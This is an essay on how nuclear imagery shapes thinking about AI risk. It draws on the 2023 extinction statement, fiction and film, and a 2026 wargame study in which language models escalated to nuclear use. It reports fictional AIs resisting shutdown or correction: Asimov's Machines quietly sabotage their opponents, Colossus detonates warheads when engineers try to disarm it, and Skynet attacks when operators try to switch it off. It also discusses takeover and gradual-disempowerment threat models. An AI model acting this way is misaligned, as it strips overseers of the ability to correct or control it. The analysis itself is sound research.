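# How nuclear imagery has shaped thinking about AI risk, and what it obscures

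## What is the nuclear picture of AI risk?

Nuclear framing means describing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through the atomic bomb, whether its physics, the scientists who built it, or the treaties and agencies that states later set up to control it. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known example, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

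The word "alongside" makes a modest comparison. It puts three dangers on one list of things that governments should work on, but leaves open how likely each is, how each would unfold and whether the same remedies suit them all. The press release's headline was already bolder, with a risk "on scale with nuclear war", and reporters followed, as in Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Elon Musk going further still and calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. In a preamble that appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the drafters gave a smaller aim, which was to "open up discussion" because people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks.

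So the sentence ranks the risk without describing how a catastrophe would happen. Readers who fill that in from memory will probably picture missiles and a mushroom cloud, which also give them an idea of how fast the catastrophe would unfold.

### The nuclear background

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the hope of getting power out of atoms as "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, retells this episode as a warning to people who now dismiss AI. Szilard had no suitable reaction until 1938, when fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium's, was discovered. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the split releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average more than one of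 these splits another nucleus, the reaction grows by itself.

The United States turned this into a weapon through the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme whose bomb laboratory J. Robert Oppenheimer directed. Its scientists exploded the first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and on Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control (the Baruch Plan of 1946) and tested its own bomb in 1949. In the arms race that followed, both sides built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles until each could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

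International control of nuclear technology developed slowly. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping weapons from spreading. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian material to weapons, followed in 1957. The Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in exchange for access to civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

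Nuclear history includes a bomb's chain reaction, which is over in about a millionth of a second, and several developments that took ten years or more. The conclusions a writer draws from comparing AI to this history depend a good deal on which of these the writer has in mind.

### Four uses of the comparison

Some writers use nuclear imagery only to convey how large the danger is. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) reports that experts in Silicon Valley expect AI to soon train its own successors and reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work. The reference to Hiroshima conveys how bad the result might be, without necessarily implying anything about how it would come about.

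Others use the physics of nuclear reactions as a model of how AI could improve. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines able to design better machines would improve very fast, which he called an "intelligence explosion". This resembles fission because each improved system builds a better one, much as each split atom sets off further splits. Used this way, the comparison amounts to a prediction about how fast AI would improve.

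A third group focuses on the physicists themselves and asks how scientists should behave when their own work may be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said at the statement's release that it was time for the kind of talks nuclear scientists held before the bomb existed. Commentators raise the same question when they ask whether AI has reached its "Oppenheimer moment".

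Finally, the call to "regulate AI like nuclear technology" covers at least two proposals, modeled on different institutions. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the founding of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an equivalent agency for AI. Klyman and Piliero add that Altman has also suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission oversees the companies that run American nuclear plants and tries to prevent accidents, whereas the IAEA tries to prevent the spread of weapons.

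These uses easily blend into each other. The 2023 press release contains three of them on a single page: scale in the headline, conduct in Hendrycks's remark about the scientists, and institutions in his statement that the world has cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI.

Academic work has mostly focused on policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz answers the usual objection, that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much, by arguing that many of these lessons do not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for talking about deterrence, shows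 which schemes failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas about governance, but not as a forecast of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, because such a forecast does depend on close similarity.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of an argument by analogy. A familiar case resembles a less familiar one in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the less familiar case plausibly has that feature too. An argument can have this form and still be weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they circle the sun and turn on an axis, and several have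 moons. These similarities are real, but they are not what made the Earth habitable, or at least they are far from enough.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse argued that an analogy supports a conclusion only if the features the two cases share are causally related to the feature one wants to carry over, and the cases do not differ in anything essential to that relation. Physicists once had much success treating heat as a kind of fluid, until they found that heat is not conserved. The theory of fluid flow depends on conservation, so for Hesse the analogy failed. Her rule is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin guessed in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no cause that connected the twelve to the thirteenth. A later version, by the philosopher Paul Bartha, requires a clear connection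 in the familiar case between the shared features and the one being carried over, and no critical difference in the new case that would break that connection.

The causal test is still the right one for predictions about AI catastrophe, because nobody has a long list of past cases to rely on in place of a known cause. An argument from nuclear weapons to AI holds only if both share whatever causes the predicted result.

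Which difference between nuclear weapons and AI is critical depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences, and decide that the differences matter more. Their question is whether governments can stop the technology from spreading, and there they have good reasons, because dozens of firms build AI and developers can do very little to recall a model once they have released it openly. But the fact that private companies lead AI development has little to do with whether an AI disaster would be sudden. A bomb is sudden because of the chain reaction in its core, so expecting an AI disaster to be sudden for the same reason requires a process in AI that feeds on itself in a similar way and meets as little resistance. Inspecting AI on the nuclear model would require a scarce physical ingredient that inspectors can find and count, and Klyman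 and Piliero see a partial match in the specialised chips on which developers train AI.

The 2023 statement can compare the scale of AI risk to that of pandemics and nuclear war without implying a shared cause. Pandemics and nuclear war, which it lists together, have no common mechanism either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies meant to make a conclusion probable from those meant only to show that an idea deserves consideration, and the statement's drafters asked for consideration. On that reading, the objection that AI is not a bomb doesn't undermine the statement, though it does matter when someone derives a timetable from the comparison.

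### The nuclear comparison as a choice

In 2023, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 metaphors for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has, and noted what each brings to a policymaker's attention. Nuclear weapons appear under use, as a "critical strategic asset", and draw attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. Another entry describes AI as a usurper of human decision-making, which draws attention to people gradually surrendering their autonomy. Both entries concern grave dangers, but a policymaker who starts from one may never consider the other. Maas does not rank the metaphors. He holds that each suits some purposes better than others, and that the harm comes from using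 one without noticing.

Research of this kind has multiplied since. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), an overview of dozens of such studies, lists Maas's scheme among the general frameworks. It reports no academic study of the metaphors in AI safety talk itself, such as "guardrails" and "alignment".

Four rivals turn up often enough to matter here, and each brings its own sense of pace.

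- **Electricity** presents AI as a general-purpose technology, one that finds a use throughout the economy. American electrification took from about 1880 to 1950.
- **The Industrial Revolution** puts work and wages at the centre. For roughly its first fifty years owners of capital prospered while workers' real wages stagnated or fell.
- **Climate change** offers a harm that builds up from ordinary activity all over the world, with no single culprit and no single day on which it happens.
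- **Social media** is the case of a product that people adopt willingly and in huge numbers, and whose effects on politics and attention become clear only once it is hard to give up.

Some writers combine the nuclear analogy with others. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks and to the Industrial Revolution for its transformation of work, and also treats it as the next step in fifty years of computing. This division is a bit too tidy, because Makrehchi's account of industrialisation also includes slower risks, such as displaced workers and the concentration of ownership in few hands.

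Some writers who compare AI to nuclear weapons explain why. *Superintelligence Strategy*, whose lead author is Hendrycks, considers electricity, software and the printing press, then calls a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies "more productive", since these too can serve peaceful ends or cause catastrophe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons for taking nuclear arms control as its main model: the stakes are comparable, AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence, and using several models at once would fragment the argument. The last two are sensible reasons for a short paper to keep to one comparison, but they concern how to present the argument, not whether the dangers of AI and the bomb have the same cause.

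Writers still disagree about whether to compare AI to nuclear weapons. In September 2026, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Kluth, 2026) recommended Cold War thinking as a way to understand the AI threat, while *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The economist Amar Bhidé had earlier rejected the comparison altogether. In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, he likens AI to telephony and vaccines, which developed gradually, and concludes that the talk of catastrophe is mistaken. That conclusion follows only if technologies that develop gradually cannot be catastrophic.

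### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

A sudden, or decisive, catastrophe is a disaster caused by one overwhelming event, such as an AI system rapidly seizing power. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes this as the conventional view of AI existential risk. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a sum of bad ones.

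Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a leap in AI's abilities or a plot among machines, and that it could still become permanent and end in human extinction.

The objection to the nuclear picture is that people who think of AI through the bomb watch for a sudden catastrophe and miss a slow loss. *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a similar point in criticising the extinction statement. It argues that likening AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack is "misleadingly simple" and risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The essay suggests a comparison with nuclear winter instead, the spreading and uncertain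 disruption of global systems that might follow a nuclear war, so it evidently objects to the image of the explosion rather than to all nuclear comparisons.

The charge consists of two claims, and the evidence for the first is stronger. The first is that writing about AI risk leans toward sudden events. Kasirzadeh reports this, as do Kulveit and colleagues. The second is that nuclear imagery helped cause that lean. Their observation cannot establish this, because the influence might run the other way. Someone who already expects a sudden catastrophe, for reasons unrelated to physics, will naturally find the bomb a fitting picture of it.

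## How did fiction join thinking machines to the bomb?

Before 1945, writers had already imagined machines taking over, both slowly and in sudden violence, so people did not need the bomb to imagine a sudden takeover. Writers had also imagined the atomic bomb itself, though the best-known of these writers kept the machines and the bomb in separate books.

### Before Hiroshima

The idea of a slow takeover by machines came first. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler treated machines as a race of living things descended from the lever and the pulley. Machines cannot yet reproduce, he argued, but people do it for them because they profit from better machines. More and more men are "daily bound down as slaves to tend them" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2022). Butler described no battle, and he thought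 the supremacy of machines was only a matter of time. He proposed declaring war on them and destroying every one at once.

It is hard to tell how serious Butler was. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, he later worked the piece into his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as "The Book of the Machines". The people of Erewhon have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, and the Book gives their reasons. Their reasoning is that if all machines vanished, down to knives and clothing, humanity would die out within six weeks. People are therefore already in the machines' power, though no machine has threatened them, and each further year of reliance makes it harder to stop relying on them.

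The idea of a violent takeover arrived with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are artificial people of flesh and blood, made in a factory and sold as cheap labour. They rise up and kill every human being but one. The catastrophe builds over ten years, though the revolt makes it look sudden. Between the opening scenes and the revolt, robots take over the world's work, governments buy them as soldiers, and women stop having children, so hardly anything still depends on people when the robots attack.

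H. G. Wells had meanwhile put "atomic bombs" into *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel without any thinking machines. Airmen drop the bombs by hand, and the bombs go on erupting for weeks, because Wells modelled them on radioactive decay, the only release of atomic energy then known. Before the bombs fall, cheap atomic power has thrown masses of people out of work. The war destroys the great cities and frightens the survivors into forming a world government. Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, the year before he thought of the chain reaction. Pierrepoint Noyes also wrote about such power in *The Pallid Giant* (1927). In a passage that Lynskey quotes in *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, Noyes asks what would become of a race that acquired unlimited power to destroy before it had the moral restraint not to use it.

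So the bomb cannot be the origin of the plot in which machines take over suddenly. The first major robot story of the atomic age suggests that the bomb also did not make that plot more popular or displace stories of slow takeover, at least not right away.

### The machines that cared too much

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, the genre's leading American magazine. Its hero, Underhill, sells household androids in a small town. Walking home one day, he passes a new showroom for humanoids, small, graceful machines whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids offer his wife a free trial. They also politely tell him that it is time to discuss closing his business, since his androids cannot compete.

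The humanoids do what their advertising promises, and they take the second half of the motto literally. Almost anything can hurt someone, so they forbid driving, using kitchen knives and most other things that people do for themselves. Underhill's daughter gives up her music because she will never play as well as a humanoid. Only the humanoids can open the doors of the rebuilt house. Anyone who stays unhappy gets drugs or brain surgery. At the end, Underhill assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy and sits with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do. The novelist David Brin, in *Jack Williamson*, describes the humanoids as creations that "betray us by doing exactly what they had been told".

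Williamson himself linked the story to the bomb in conversations from the mid-1980s, which McCaffery (1991) published as *An Interview with Jack Williamson*. He said he wrote it right after the war, "when the shadow of the atomic bomb had just fallen over SF", and that it grew out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run.

Williamson also named two other sources. His conscious idea came from an abandoned story about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, gravity and radiation far better than he could. He took his theme from it, that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". He realised only much later that the emotion came from his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico. His mother, who was afraid of scorpions, kidnappers and mountain lions, kept him in his crib for too long, and he blamed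 this for a lifelong distrust of benevolent protection.

Williamson was recalling this some forty years later, but the 1947 text supports his account. Underhill's boyhood dream was to build nuclear power plants. The editorial printed just before the story explains how the Manhattan Project used Teflon, a new plastic, to handle corrosive uranium gas. In the story, an old lodger in Underhill's house turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. An earlier discovery of his had led to weapons that devastated his home planet, and he built the humanoids as a safety measure against something like nuclear war, so that people could never do such a thing again.

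Williamson's account therefore holds, with the bomb as one of three sources. Some people learned from Hiroshima that a well-meant invention can have effects its makers didn't intend, and this can happen slowly as well as suddenly. Thinking about the bomb therefore didn't lead only to stories about explosions, as a simple version of the charge against nuclear imagery claims.

The story resembles gradual disempowerment in how people lose their influence. Each household accepts a service that really is better, and the result is a society in which nobody decides anything. But gradual disempowerment can happen without machines conspiring, whereas the humanoids are in effect one machine, directed from a distant planet according to a single plan. They also take over Underhill's town very quickly.

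Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* presents the story as an example of how science fiction writers often comment on each other's work. The humanoids' motto is close to the Laws of Robotics that Isaac Asimov introduced in 1942, under which a robot must obey people and must not let them come to harm. Asimov's most ambitious story about machine rule, "The Evitable Conflict", followed in the same magazine in 1950.

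In Asimov's story, four computers called the Machines manage the world economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small errors turn up, such as a canal behind schedule and a steel surplus. The head of the world government suspects sabotage, but the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Each error takes money or position from people in a movement that wants to get rid of the Machines. Since humanity would suffer without them, the Machines have concluded that protecting people means protecting themselves, and they try to do as little damage as possible in the process.

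This story matches gradual disempowerment more closely than Williamson's does. The change takes years, nobody gets hurt, and hardly anyone notices. The opponents who might have stopped it end up in less important jobs. Calvin even approves. When her host protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she replies that it never really had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces and war. Readers in 1950, with a nuclear arms race just beginning, could reasonably have found that tempting.

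### The computer with the launch controls

A writer who wants a computer to threaten the world has to explain how a machine without hands could do so. Asimov had his computers manage the economy, which works well on the page but is difficult to film. By the 1960s, writers could simply give the computer control of missiles. It then didn't need an army of robots or years of gradual influence.

In Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), an alien lands in Washington with a robot and warns that humans must live in peace or be destroyed if they take atomic weapons into space. Robots like this one police the alien's own civilisation and can destroy any aggressor, an arrangement the film presents as wise. PopMatters' *Today's AI Sublime Was Forged in Cold War Cinema's Atomic Monsters* describes the film as one of a series of bomb films that prepared audiences for today's fears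 about AI.

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that was filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American president gives a computer sole control of the country's missiles because it will respond to an attack without fear, anger or hesitation. Its designers seal it inside a mountain so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus soon discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles, and in the film the governments back down too late to save a Soviet target. Engineers then secretly try to disarm the warheads during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and sets off warheads in their silos.

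The danger in *Colossus* comes from a decision that cannot be undone. The computer's designers or the president could have stopped the project before it was switched on, but nobody can stop it afterwards, because the defences that protect it from enemies protect it just as well from its owners. The takeover is quick, but life afterwards is much like life under the humanoids. Colossus promises to abolish war and hunger, and predicts that people will come to love it.

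In *WarGames* (1983), the US Air Force replaces its missile crews with a computer after about a fifth of them fail to turn their launch keys in a drill. The computer constantly simulates nuclear wars. A teenager dials into it by accident, thinks he has found a games company, and picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer doesn't want power, but it keeps playing after he hangs up. It fills the command centre's screens with a Soviet attack that isn't happening and starts working out the real launch codes.

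In WarGames (1983), officers might retaliate against a simulated attack that unfolds over a few days. Then, within minutes, the computer might find the launch codes and fire the missiles by itself. A general averts the first danger by waiting to see whether any bombs land. The teenager who broke into the computer averts the second by getting it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. Ronald Reagan saw the film that June and asked his generals whether anyone could really break into such computers. Their answer led to a 1984 directive on computer security, so the film's best-known effect on policy concerned hacking rather than computers that might launch missiles by themselves.

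In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, a defence computer that controls the United States' weapons, decides in a microsecond that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war before anyone understands what it is. The film treats the war as past history, and the survivors' only hope is time travel. In the 1991 sequel, Skynet goes online, learns at an accelerating rate (much as Alan Turing and I. J. Good had speculated in their technical writing), and becomes self-aware after 25 days. When its operators try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia's counterattack will kill the operators.

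In all three plots the catastrophe is fast mainly because missiles are fast. Even Skynet, the fastest thinker of the three, kills with weapons that were already on alert. People had built those weapons and then, for understandable reasons, given a computer control of them. In any real government, that decision would take years of budgets, tests and arguments. The films cover it in an opening scene or a line of dialogue, so audiences see the sudden disaster but little of the gradual handover of control that came before it.

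It is hard to say whether films like these crowded out the slower story, since a few famous titles cannot show how common each plot was. The medium must have had some influence, because a mushroom cloud is much easier to film than a man with nothing to do. The PopMatters essay contrasts the blinding flashes and ruined cities of atomic cinema with a fear of AI that it calls "disquietingly formless". Williamson told McCaffery that *Star Trek* once bought "With Folded Hands" and that he worked on the script for a long time. The producer liked the last version, but someone at the network turned it down.

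### The plot returns as an experiment

*AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, describes 21 games he ran at King's College London in which language models played the leaders of two states in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The imaginary states were modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with more troops.

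Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their thirty options, described in words, ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Any nuclear-level move, even a threat, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more violent, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

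At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, designed for battlefield targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In 76 per cent, the players threatened strategic strikes, which are aimed at cities and the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice through the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. No player used any of the eight options for giving ground. Deadlines made a big difference to GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually because it held back, but won six of eight when the game had a fixed end and waiting meant defeat.

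These results depend partly on the rules and instructions, and a human player who wanted to win might have done much the same. The side that made the more violent move gained territory in proportion to the gap in violence, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities counted for little until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. Some of the instructions also strongly encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

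Payne's best reply is that the same rules produced very different play. When GPT-5.2 faced itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons in forty turns. So the rules encouraged escalation but did not force it. Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he expected newer models to replace these three soon. The safest conclusion is that a model's caution in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, particularly one with a deadline.

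The New York Post went further, calling the models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it could not support that comparison, although he cites an earlier experiment in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts. A news story reposted as Awesome Capital's *AI models more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts* (2026) likened the models to the machine in *WarGames*, though that machine ends by refusing to play. King's College London was more careful. The headline of its *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the figure to threats, though the figure for actual use was the same. The OECD's register of AI incidents, in *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), listed the study as a hazard,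 its category for events that could plausibly lead to harm.

Payne used the old stories too. His summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), takes its title from *WarGames* and ends with a joke on the line of scripture that Oppenheimer made famous. But he told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He was concerned instead that armed forces already use such systems to advise the people who make decisions.

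### Singer's objection

P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, replied in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026). He thinks the study drew so much attention because it fitted a story people already knew, which he traces back to the 1957 film *The Invisible Boy*. He also thinks researchers and governments have spent too much effort on that story.

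Singer gives several reasons why governments will not let AI decide on nuclear war. Opponents could fool such a system by manipulating the data it receives, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. His main argument is political, that leaders who would not let a machine choose a judge will hardly let it make the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats are even less inclined to share power. Armies want AI for repeatedly finding and hitting moving targets, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

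Singer considers three other routes to war more likely, and in all of them people give the order. The first is an arms race in which each government believes that second place means permanent defeat, and so feels less safe the more it spends. The second is miscalculation. Inspectors can count warheads, but nobody can measure a rival's AI with any confidence, so governments could repeat the mistake of the "missile gap", the Soviet lead that Americans wrongly believed in around 1960. Faked images and overconfident commanders add to this risk. The third is speed, because missiles that use AI to steer around defences could cut the time for judging an attack from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. He would rather governments limited such missiles than passed symbolic bans on AI launching them.

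This is a good correction about who is likely to start a war, and Singer makes it largely with examples from the nuclear age. His charge of fixation is less well supported, because he lists many funders of research on AI and nuclear weapons but does not compare their spending with spending on the risks he thinks deserve more attention. Those risks all lead to a war, so his account, too, omits the slow loss of human influence.

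His confidence that leaders will keep the decision is also in tension with his warning that they will have less time to make it. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton quoted by Common Dreams, expects extremely short timelines to give military planners "stronger incentives to rely on AI". A president with six minutes might keep full legal authority over the launch and still have little information except a machine's reading of the radar. In a very similar scene in *WarGames*, the general has to decide whether to believe his screens.

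## Why do AI researchers compare themselves with the atomic scientists?

Films have imagined a computer in control of nuclear missiles, but AI researchers who turn to nuclear history more often think of the physicists, who saw the bomb coming from 1933 onwards and had to decide what to do about it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he identifies with one of them, Leo Szilard. The Information reported in 2026 that Amodei's favourite books include Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), in which Szilard is a central character. Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies and had Rhodes come to speak.

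The physicists appeal to people in AI because they understood a great danger before any government did. They also disagreed about how to respond, and Szilard himself changed course. He tried to keep the discovery secret, then urged the American president to act on it, and in 1945 opposed dropping the bomb on Japan. Researchers who take him as a model can therefore justify very different choices.

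### How physicists became the main characters

Physicists were a small part of the Manhattan Project. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, around 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Scientific work took 8 per cent of the money, while separating the two kinds of uranium in enormous factories took about 60 per cent. Public accounts gave physicists a larger role. Physics Today's *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* points to early newspaper coverage and to the Smyth Report, the government's first public account of the project, which described the physics in detail and played down the chemists, engineers and metallurgists. It also attributes the fascination to the common belief that scientists, being highly educated, must also be morally upstanding.

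After the war, some of the physicists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to warn the public about nuclear war. Since 1947, its Doomsday Clock has shown how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight representing the moment of destruction. The Bulletin now covers AI too, and its contributors include Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety. The experts also move the clock's hand for slow dangers such as climate change, but the clock can represent these only as less time before a single moment.

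Institutes that study threats to human survival later looked for lessons in what the physicists had done. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, published a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Szilard's patent on the chain reaction among its examples of people acting early against a new danger.

Christopher Nolan's 2023 film *Oppenheimer* brought the atomic physicists to a mass audience, along with the idea of an "Oppenheimer moment", when scientists realise what they have made. A young machine ethics researcher wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute about hearing a woman in the bathroom queue after the film say she was grateful that she would never have to carry such a burden. The researcher stayed quiet, afraid of having to carry one someday.

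### The day after "moonshine"

The story of Rutherford and Szilard makes a good warning to sceptics about AI because Szilard seems to have refuted the great expert overnight, though all he had the next day was an idea. His experiments found no substance that would sustain a chain reaction, and the first atomic explosion came twelve years after he had the idea. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 and made little of it. Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms, and he was right that this takes far more energy than it yields.

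Ord's history of those years is more unsettling than the one-day version, because some of the world's best physicists looked at the decisive result for four years without recognising it, then found the next step easy. Enrico Fermi's team was already splitting uranium in 1934, but thought it was making new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize partly for this mistake. The chemist Ida Noddack proposed the correct explanation the same year, without proof, and had little influence. Otto Hahn recognised fission only in December 1938. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw, within about a week of each other, that a chain reaction might be possible.

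Experts also made mistakes in the other direction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, estimated that an explosive mass of uranium would weigh 44 tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, put the figure at "a pound or two" for nearly pure uranium-235, the rare kind that splits easily. The real figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, so their estimate was at least fifty times too low. Their memorandum started the British bomb project.

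The episode is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something will never happen. It doesn't help anyone guess a date, and it is little evidence of how often such dismissals are wrong, because people forget the experts who dismissed things that never arrived.

### Szilard's secrets

Szilard's attempts to keep the chain reaction from Germany are the usual example of an early warning that did some good. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's investigation of this example. Szilard secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, and the British Admiralty took over the patent in 1936. Grace could not establish whether he wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but it did neither.

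He had more success with his colleagues. When news of fission broke in January 1939, Szilard decided to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about chain reactions. He eventually persuaded Fermi, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, in March and April, and its second paper showed that fission releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office had its own project. Grace concludes that the French publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes. This kind of voluntary silence works only if everyone who can make the discovery joins in, and the Paris team didn't.

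Two later successes were narrower. In 1940 Szilard persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on how to make what we now call plutonium for use in a bomb. He also got Fermi to withhold results showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which came from plants that the Allies could sabotage. It is unclear how much this secrecy helped, because Ord reports that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but perhaps not by much, since it fell far behind for other reasons, including the emigration of half of Germany's frequently cited nuclear physicists.

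Secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had disappeared from the journals. After the war they compared two editions of the Smyth Report sentence by sentence, found that the second left out a line about a problem in reactors, and so learned that the problem mattered. By then their spies had brought them thousands of pages. Ord infers that even an AI laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would have its main ideas leak within about two months to two years. A company that plans to build powerful AI first, and to work out how to control it just before the end, would probably have no lead left in which to do that work. This seems to me the most useful lesson in the history, and it doesn't depend on AI resembling a bomb.

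### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer met a group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, wondered whether the heat of an explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing heat that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. In Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, he consults Einstein, who had no part in the project. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, reports that Nolan chose Einstein because everyone knows who he is.

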